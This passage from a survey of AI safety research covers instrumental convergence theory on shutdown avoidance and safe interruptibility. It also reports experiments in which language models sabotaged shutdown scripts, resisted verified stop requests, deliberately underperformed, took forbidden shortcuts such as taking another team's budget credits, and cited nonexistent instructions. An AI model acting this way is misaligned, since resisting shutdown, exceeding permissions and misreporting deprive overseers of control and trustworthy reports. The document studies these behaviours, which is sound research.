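Reward hacking remains a problem in this design because the cost is still a proxy for what people want. The perception module is a neural network, so it may be vulnerable to adversarial images. Prediction errors can still build up over long plans.

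Planning also adds a kind of optimization that ordinary language models mostly lack after training. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, and nothing searches for the highest-scoring output unless a program selects among several answers. A planner runs a new search in every situation, so a flaw in its cost or world model that never mattered in testing could determine its behavior the first time exploiting that flaw improves a plan's score. Using more computing power to search longer could increase this risk without any change to the network.

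Engineers do, however, know where to look for faults in these planners, because the world model and the critic are separate parts with known roles. Byrnes, despite his criticism, considers this an advantage, even if each part is hard to interpret. Engineers can run a plan in an independent simulator before the robot acts, as Tian and colleagues did, or replace the cost function without retraining the world model. They have no comparable way to separate a language model's predictions from its goals.

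### How little capable planners have been tested

Researchers have tested latent world models mainly on small tasks such as navigating mazes, pushing blocks and moving robot arms. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is among the most advanced. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and after further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that researchers associated with LeCun found, in preprints from May 2026, that current models of this kind remain brittle.

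None of these tests gave the planner a guardrail it could gain by breaking, a scorer it could deceive or a person who might switch it off. The planners' lack of serious misconduct is therefore no more informative than AlphaFold's. The experiments on model exploitation are more useful because the planners could fail in the predicted way and often did. But those experiments measured whether a plan reached its goal, so how often a planner would break a guardrail is still unknown.

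Board games provide some evidence about far more capable planners. KataGo plays Go better than any human. Its critic, a network that estimates who is winning, guides its search. It doesn't need a learned world model because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2023 that an opponent they trained to beat KataGo won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The opponent let KataGo surround some of its stones, then encircled the surrounding group. KataGo kept judging that group safe until it was too late to save. The opponent found this mistake, not KataGo's own search. Still, KataGo's critic had a serious flaw that millions of games of self-play had not revealed, even though KataGo could predict the result of every move perfectly.

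## Avoiding shutdown: the theory and small learning agents

In the experiments on planners, nobody could switch the planner off partway through its task. According to a 2008 argument, a capable planner would try to avoid being switched off, as would almost any other system with a goal. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works, so if it is sound, resistance to shutdown should be among the failures most likely to carry over between architectures.

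### The instrumental convergence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a workshop in 2008. In the published transcript, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on one particular architecture as it learned and improved itself. On this view, differences in design would matter less and less. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the resulting "drives" as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off.

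Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the argument more general. Applied to shutdown, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent can do more for that goal if it is still running than if it is off.
3. The agent can recognize this, and can affect whether it keeps running.
4. The agent does what it expects to advance its goal, unless something else it values counts for more.
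5. Therefore, agents with many different final goals will tend to avoid shutdown.

If the argument is right, a machine could resist shutdown without a fear of death or other human instincts. Bostrom compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble and not because they feel a drive to do it. The argument therefore answers a common criticism, made by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, that people who expect machines to seek dominance are projecting human instincts onto them.

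Premise 2 has exceptions. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect one particular copy. An agent would also have no reason to resist shutdown if it expected its replacement to pursue the same goal better.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines "incentive" precisely using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for the score it maximizes, and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second.

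In a simple example, a robot that cleans offices has a shutdown button on its back, which it can cover before it starts. In a diagram of this example, arrows run to whether the robot stays on from two places: the robot's decision about covering the button, because nobody can press a covered button, and a person's attempt to press it. Whether the robot stays on affects its score, which is the number of rooms it cleans. The decision also affects the score directly, because covering the button takes time.

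Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. Let U be the score and d a decision the agent could make. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of deciding, there is some d for which

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

E stands for the average. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under d, while the decision's other effects stay the same. Suppose the robot cleans ten rooms if nobody stops it. Covering the button takes as long as cleaning one room, and leaving it uncovered carries a 40 percent chance of a shutdown before the robot cleans anything. The robot cleans nine rooms if it covers the button and an average of six if it doesn't, so the optimal robot covers it. If it still lost that time but faced the 40 percent risk of shutdown again, the average would fall from 9 to 5.4, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive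 over whether it stays on.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision, through X, to the score. Engineers can therefore remove the incentive by breaking the path at either end. They could put the button where the robot can't reach it, or change the score so that shutdown no longer affects it. Everitt and colleagues suggest the second kind of change for a system that recommends posts. They would reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, because the system could raise actual clicks by manipulating those opinions. Similarly, the robot could earn credit for the rooms it would have cleaned without the shutdown. The predicted number of rooms could not depend on the shutdown at all, or the incentive would return.

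Removing a robot's incentive to resist shutdown doesn't give it an incentive to obey. If shutdown is a spoken request that the robot could ignore, the robot needs what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive, which exists only if the request carries information that helps the robot score well. A robot scored only on clean rooms learns nothing useful from "please stop". If its score also depended on whether people wanted the cleaning, the request would affect its decision.

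The diagram doesn't show how the decision is made, so it applies equally to a planner, a language model or a person, provided that they choose what maximizes the score. A path from the decision through the shutdown to the score shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. If nobody ever tried to press the cleaning robot's button, the path would still be there, but covering the button would just waste time.

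### A choice with four end states

The diagrams start from a known score, but predicting what an agent will do when its goal is unknown requires considering many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained networks don't necessarily pursue reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutdown leads to one end state, O. If the agent stays on, it can choose among three others, A, B and C. The four states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is optimal only if O has the highest, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

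One can also count rearrangements of a fixed set of rewards. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and shutdown is optimal only in the six where O gets the 4. Swapping O's reward with that of A, B or C turns each of those six into three different assignments that favor staying on. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be optimal in 99 percent of assignments.

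Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit, and "most" in their theorems means at least half of every orbit in which the two options differ. This avoids having to assume a distribution of goals. They also define a state's power as the average value an agent could obtain from it over a range of goals, leaving out the reward for already being there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

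V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The state in which the agent can still choose A, B or C has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

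An action can lead to more power and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the action leading to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour. The result about shutdown is therefore not true by definition, as it would be if "power" meant whatever helps an agent reach its goal.

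The shutdown theorem has demanding assumptions. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can observe them all and behaves optimally. Rewards depend only on the state, and the agent can never leave a shutdown state. The agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so what happens on the way to an end state doesn't matter.

Whether staying on is optimal depends heavily on the agent's patience. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, suppose that staying on delays the final reward by one step and that the step itself earns nothing. Staying on is then optimal if γ times the best of the three rewards exceeds O's reward, which happens with probability 0.75γ. This probability is 74 percent when γ is 0.99 but only 37.5 percent when γ is 0.5, so an impatient agent would usually take the shutdown.

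Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are seldom fully observable, that trained systems are seldom optimal, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward rather than picking one at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule takes some setting θ, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The rule is retargetable if each setting that leads to shutdown can be turned into n settings that lead to staying on, without producing the same setting twice. In each orbit, at least n times as many settings then favor staying on as favor shutdown. In the example with four end states, n is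 3.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, who meets a ghost if he goes left and can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. A rule that maximizes the value of the outcome is retargetable, and so is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only when the number is 1. A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because no change of setting changes its choice.

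A rule that picks an outcome at random also counts as retargetable. It avoids the ghost two times out of three, and an agent that chose at random among O, A, B and C would stay on three times out of four, as often as the optimal agent with an unknown goal. Frequent survival is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing any goal. A better test is whether it will risk losing something to survive. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 0.5, its best alternative at 0.9, and a failed attempt to resist at 0. If it maximizes expected value, it will resist only when the chance of failure is below about 44 percent, whereas the random agent's choices wouldn't depend on that chance.

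Training also shapes an agent's goals, so drawing goals at random may be a poor way to model them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. It uses the example of the video game CoinRun, in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

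Suppose such an agent later enters a situation where every state it can reach is new, and one available action shuts it down. Its training rewards don't determine how it values the new states, so swapping the value of the shutdown state with that of any other new state doesn't contradict the training. If there are n states the agent can keep returning to, and it is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown.

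Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit the agent's training. Real training favors some goals over others that fit equally well. They also assume that the agent never encountered the shutdown state during training. If developers had shut it down many times and rewarded it for cooperating, training would have constrained that state's value, and the proof wouldn't apply. The result shows that training may not determine whether an agent avoids shutdown, but it doesn't establish what a trained network will do.

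### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This objection applies to premise 4 of the shutdown argument, since an agent may have a reason to stay on but a stronger reason to let people switch it off.

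Thorstad also argues that counting rearranged goals reveals little about any actual agent. An agent that assigns the highest reward to O will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 possible assignments would have kept it on. The count is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other goals. Krakovna and Kramar give one reason to think it could have, since training may not determine the values of new states, but that reason depends on their assumption of a random pick.

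Another of Thorstad's objections uses the counting argument against itself. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying out of it leads to three, the same counting makes Dreamland optimal in nine cases out of twelve. Engineers could then solve the problem by offering every AI a large enough Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then the number of states isn't what matters in the original argument either.

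I find the second possibility more plausible for most goals, and it exposes the weak point in the count.

The four end states in the example had independent rewards. If the agent valued A, B and C equally, staying on would be optimal only half the time.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a defense that doesn't rely on counting different end states. An agent that stays on can usually still do nothing, which produces roughly the same result as shutdown. Staying on then offers everything that shutdown does, and possibly more. If the agent in the four-state example can stay on and still switch itself off later, staying on is strictly better in three cases out of four and equally good in the fourth. An agent that breaks ties at random would therefore stay on 87.5 percent of the time. Adding a Dreamland wouldn't change this, as long as an agent that stayed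 on could still enter it later.

Tarsney distinguishes degrees of convergence. If one option includes all the possibilities of another and adds some, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose it. If the option improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. If the option offers a larger set of different possibilities, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative. This last case is closest to Turner and colleagues' theorem.

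Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studied agents with randomly selected desires and found some biases, including toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering people might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow warns that one can define power in a way that makes its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney replies that even his own simple results imply that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to stay on.

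Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit the simple pattern. Resisting shutdown may use up resources, provoke people or ruin the agent's chance of cooperating with them later, so the agent may lose options it would have kept by accepting shutdown. Without knowing the agent's goals, one often can't say which choice gives it more power. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since they would have less to lose.

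Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he is right that a theorem about staying on doesn't establish it. The argument better supports the narrower claim that differently built agents will resist shutdown. It gives a reason to expect resistance when an agent gives up little by staying on and nothing else it values favors shutdown.

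### Two learning rules and one off switch

The theorems vary the goal and hold the agent's competence fixed. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that the learning rule matters too, even when the environment and rewards stay the same. They considered a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more. Fetching earns more reward, but when it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay inside, which nobody intended.

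The outcome depends on how the robot estimates the value of its actions. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the robot moves this estimate toward a target. Two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the robot takes there. Sarsa uses a′, whereas Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the robot takes it.

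Suppose the robot earns 6 points for sorting and 10 for completing a trip outside. These numbers are invented, and we assume no discounting. On half the trips, a person overrides the robot and makes it return with no points. The robot can also disable the override before it leaves, but it loses 1 point for doing so.

| Choice | Average points earned | Q-learning estimate | Sarsa estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
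| Sort inside | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go outside | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Disable the override, then go outside | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The Q-learning robot goes outside and leaves the override alone. It estimates the value of going outside as if it will then fetch the boxes, and being forced to return doesn't change the reward for fetching them. The Sarsa robot includes the forced returns in its estimate, so it disables the override. If it couldn't, it would stay inside.

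Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behavior it eventually learns. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, including that interruptions still leave the agent enough opportunity to explore. Standard Sarsa lacks the property, but they showed how to modify it so that its update target uses an action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one imposed by the interruption.

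The Q-learning robot is indifferent to the override because it overestimates its reward. It estimates 10 points but gets an average of 5, less than either alternative. A developer who compared robots by total reward would therefore prefer one that disables the override, so the incentive still exists even though this learning rule doesn't respond to it.

Q-learning's indifference also depends on how the robot records the interruption. Suppose it records that it tried to fetch boxes and, half the time, found itself back inside with nothing. Q-learning would then treat the interruption as part of the environment and lower its estimate for fetching to 5. Disabling the override would be the best choice, as it is under Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong's result covers only interruptions that replace the agent's action.

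AI Safety Gridworlds, the 2017 collection from DeepMind that includes the tomato-watering task, also has an off-switch task. The agent walks toward a goal and crosses a tile where an interruption stops it half the time. A button away from the direct route disables the interruption. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, each step subtracts 1, the direct route takes 10 steps, the detour to the button adds 4, and an interrupted agent loses 100 points waiting for the episode to end. The direct route then averages −30 points and the detour earns 36, so the agent has a strong incentive to press the button.

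The DeepMind researchers tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole collection. A2C learns from its current behavior, as Sarsa does, and Rainbow descends from Q-learning. They concluded that neither agent could solve the tasks satisfactorily. Both agents combine many techniques, so comparing them is a less direct test of the learning rules than comparing Q-learning with Sarsa.

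Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt extended the analysis in 2021 to any situation in which something changes an agent's action before the agent carries it out. They found that some common learning algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others go to varying lengths to avoid changes that reduce their reward. An evolutionary method, which keeps whichever policy earns the most, would select the policy that disables the override in the warehouse, since that policy earns 9 points. Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can choose an algorithm that keeps an agent from learning to circumvent interruptions.

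The drawback of that choice is that the agent will also ignore harmful changes to its actions. If damage to a wheel makes a robot turn left whenever it tries to go straight, the robot should learn to avoid whatever causes the damage. But an agent that learns as if its chosen actions were always carried out has no reason to do so.

### What an architecture needs in order to resist shutdown

The incentive-level explanation applies only if the consequences of shutdown affect the system's choices. A system that looks only a few seconds ahead, for example, may have no reason to avoid a shutdown planned for the afternoon. Very different designs can meet this condition. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) define planning toward internal goals as representing possible outcomes, predicting which actions lead to them, and consistently choosing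 actions that lead to favored ones. They note that a system with separate planning modules could do this, as could a single network that had learned to do it implicitly.

The system also needs either a model that predicts shutdown or experience of it, because otherwise it has nothing to respond to. Ofria's digital organisms had no model of anything, but their population had gained experience through selection under test, though no single organism had it.

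Finally, the system needs a way to prevent the shutdown. The cleaning robot has no incentive to control its button if it can't affect whether the button works. AlphaFold also lacks a way to prevent its shutdown.

LeCun's planner could meet all these conditions. Its cost function makes consequences matter, and a robot working near people could easily have both an off switch and an arm that can block the switch. If its world model predicts that a switched-off robot won't finish the task, plans that prevent shutdown will have a lower cost unless a guardrail rules them out. Engineers could build the world model to always predict as if nobody will use the switch. Like the Q-learning robot, the planner would then have no incentive to prevent shutdown. But it also couldn't prepare for one, for example by putting down a pan of hot oil.

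For language models, the least certain condition is whether shutdown affects their choices. Their training data contains a great deal about shutdown, and as agents they often have the means to interfere with it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what these models do when instructions or events threaten to stop them.

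## Avoiding shutdown: tests on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gave language models a reason to avoid shutdown and a way to do it. Each model worked through simple math problems on a computer that it controlled by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would soon shut down. The model could edit the script that performed the shutdown.

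Palisade Research (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of its first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs after Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with this instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted even without it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of tests even when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown even if it had not finished the task.

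Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended the experiment to thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) summarizes their results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told that shutdown mattered more than the current task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

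### Three explanations for the sabotage

The models may have had an incentive to finish the task. A model that shuts down can't solve the remaining problems, so disabling the shutdown script helps it finish. When Palisade asked models to explain the sabotage, they often gave this reason. Their explanations are weak evidence, however, because one model also cited a nonexistent instruction to override the shutdown.

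The incentive could also be left over from training. One commenter on Palisade's post suggested that these models act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end, as in reinforcement learning. They rewrote the prompt so that, after a shutdown warning, a model would earn points only for letting the shutdown happen. With this prompt, telling the models they would never run again made no appreciable difference.

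Imitation is a mechanism-level explanation. Human writing has many characters, including computers, who fight for their lives, and a model may respond to a shutdown scenario as such a character would. When Palisade warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", every model it tested resisted shutdown more. That result is consistent with both imitation and a real preference for survival. Palisade also thinks the models probably recognized the situation as fictional.

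Unclear instructions may also have contributed to the sabotage. The prompt asked for answers to all the problems, then asked the model to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from giving them, so a model could reasonably be unsure which request mattered more. But ambiguity can't explain the sabotage by itself, because a model with no inclination to finish the problems would have no reason to edit the script. The ambiguity explanation therefore assumes both that the model has an incentive to finish and that clear instructions would outweigh it.

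### What clearer instructions did

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested this with a similar setup at Google DeepMind. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. In the first four conditions, they counted a run as compliant only if the model responded to the warning by immediately requesting the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

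| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and the prompt explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates Gemini's defiance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted submitting answers early or reading the script as noncompliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Still, some of the failures after an advance instruction were attempts to disable or rename the script.

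With clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs per condition. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setup is unlikely to be above about 0.3 percent, though the models could resist shutdown again in a different setup.

The last condition is especially informative because it removed the conflict between shutdown and the task without making the instructions clearer. If Gemini had been playing a character who feared death, a shutdown after the last problem should have been as threatening as one before it. But Gemini behaved differently in the two cases, as expected if it had an incentive to finish the task.

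Uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge may also have influenced Gemini. This possibility appears in its working notes in a third of the noncompliant runs without an advance instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking a key will end the game. A player might reasonably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

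Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's prompts in their own setup and confirmed that these worked less well than their own prompt. One reason may be that their prompt told the model to keep requesting problems. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown.

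Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the sabotage to a general drive to survive, and that both teams thought it came largely from a drive to complete the task. They also argued that finding a prompt that removes a behavior doesn't explain it, since some prompt can remove almost any behavior. The same reasoning applies to prompts that produce a behavior, so it matters how long researchers searched for one. Palisade's researchers said they had found the resistance in roughly the second setup they tried.

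Thorstad objects that the experiment used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from this experiment. They matter less for explaining the sabotage, on which the two teams' results agree fairly well.

### Shutdown requests that a model can verify

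A model may also doubt that a shutdown request comes from someone entitled to make it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and recorded what each of seven newer models did next. The models could ask for a signature check to confirm that the request came from the authorized operator.

In 63,000 tests, models failed to stop 0.8 percent of the time on one software benchmark, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent, on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. Its rate on that benchmark was 47.5 percent in a smaller set of runs without signatures. Claude Fable 5 failed to stop 23 percent of the time without signatures and never with them.

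Ignoring an unsigned request can be the right decision. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files that the agents read while working, and obeying these requests would be a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore caution about instructions from an unknown source, and a test without signed requests can't distinguish this caution from resistance.

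Doubt about the source doesn't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a fix it had finished. An incentive to finish can evidently outweigh a clear, verified instruction, although it rarely did in these tests.

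### Designing tests that reveal motives

Even when a matched control changes only one fact, the way researchers found the scenario can bias the comparison. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call this problem circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model faces replacement and see no misbehavior. They reword it until some appears, then remove the threat, and the misbehavior declines. They chose that wording because it produced misbehavior with the threat present, perhaps partly by luck, so they should expect less misbehavior after almost any change. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehavior.

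Kroiz, Singh and colleagues built more than 20 test environments and drew five recommendations from them in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026). The behavior being studied should have several plausible causes, and it should not be one that training obviously taught. The user's wishes should be clear, the environment should not hint that the model ought to misbehave, and the situation should be realistic.

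A test in which DeepSeek R1 appeared to fail on purpose shows why the user's wishes must be clear. R1 read a file warning that if it scored above 50 percent in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn what it knew. R1 could answer nearly every question correctly, but it scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but in its notes R1 had combined the warning with a sentence about wanting to see whether it could be deployed, and had concluded that the user wanted a low score. When Kroiz and colleagues removed that sentence and marked the consequences as information for developers, low scores fell to between 4 and 7 percent of runs, close to R1's ordinary error rate. The revision also made the consequences less prominent, so it was not a perfectly matched control. Still, the result shows how easily confusion can look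 like a motive. *Model Incrimination* (2026) also addresses this problem.

Even a well-matched comparison can measure the wrong thing. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had 23 models decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted it as self-preservation when a model favored itself in both roles. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering.

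Because the figures are identical, the assigned role must cause any consistent difference between the two answers. But a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would score 100 percent even if it had no tendency to preserve itself. The proposed replacement isn't in use yet, so it has no continued operation to protect. The test therefore measures how strongly a role biases a model's judgment, which is useful to know but differs from resistance to shutdown.

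### *Instrumental Choices*

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko applied the five recommendations to seven office-like computing tasks in *Instrumental Choices* (2026). Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. Two tasks involve a form of shutdown. In one, an agent must save a training run that a cost control is about to end, and the shortcut is to disable the control. In the other, the agent must submit an analysis before its machine goes out of service, and the shortcut is to tamper with the process that retires the machine.

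The other shortcuts are taking budget credits from another team, using an account with extra privileges, overriding a maintenance freeze, moving funds into a restricted reserve to pass an audit, and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. Some of these are standard examples of instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, and others only resemble them.

Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight variants, for 1,680 runs in total. Programs then checked the files and services for evidence that the agent had taken the shortcut, so the main score did not depend on the agent's own account. The table gives the number of runs with a shortcut. Most of these counts were calculated from the published differences between variants.

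| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague rule instead of a clear prohibition | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

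Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rules permitted it in 18 of these runs, so agents broke a rule by taking it in at most 68. Across the five variants that clearly prohibited the shortcut, the rate was also 5.1 percent.

Blocking the approved procedure made the shortcut the only way to complete the task, and its use rose from 4 runs to 37. The prohibition was the same in both variants, so a general indifference to rules would not explain the increase. The transcripts also suggest that agents wanted to finish the task. A review supported this reading in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the approved procedure first. (The other three appear to be scoring errors.)

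The comparison between the two permitted shortcuts is a cleaner test because only usefulness changes. When the shortcut no longer helped, its use fell from 17 runs to one, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. If agents had taken it out of curiosity, or simply because the rules allowed it, they should have kept taking it. The drop is good evidence that an incentive affected their choices.

Critical stakes and existential framing made almost no difference to the number of shortcuts. If the agents were imitating characters in danger, dramatic language should have prompted more of that imitation, and so more shortcuts. The counts are too low to rule out a small effect, since even a doubling from four runs to eight could easily be chance. But dramatic language clearly had a much smaller effect than a blocked procedure.

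### Why two Gemini models took most of the shortcuts

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts. They took one in about 17 percent of their runs, compared with 2.2 percent for the other eight models combined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

All ten models faced the same tasks through the same software, so the opportunities and rewards in the environment can't explain this difference. In one budget task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both tried the approved measures and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

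All ten are also language models, so text prediction alone can't explain the difference either. The difference most likely comes from training, which may have taught some models that an honest report of failure is acceptable and others that they must finish the task. The experiment can't confirm this, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not vary the training.

On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Providing an official way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18. That changed the incentive, because the agent could now complete the task honestly. But a simple reminder to report obstacles and follow policy also reduced the figure to 4 of 18, even though taking the shortcut was still the only way to complete the task. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the rule's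 prominence matters as well as the payoff.

A model that takes shortcuts in one test does not necessarily resist shutdown in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the worst performers here, failed to stop in at most 1.1 percent of the tests with signatures in *ShutdownMod*.

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a more mixed influence of incentives in a much larger experiment. They varied twelve features of eleven scenarios and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and the instructions about how independently to act. To measure each feature's effect, they fitted the model

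log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where p is the probability of misbehavior, b is a baseline for that model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. The strategic and nonstrategic features explained about equal shares of the behavior.

Conflicting goals had a large and fairly consistent effect, but it hardly mattered whether misbehaving would achieve anything. This seems to contradict the result for useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. The difference may be because agents in that study could find out from their tools what a shortcut would accomplish. Järviniemi and colleagues say their cues about effectiveness were often subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed them. If the models did notice, the result would count against the view that they choose actions for their consequences.

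### Whether reinforcement learning increases instrumental behavior

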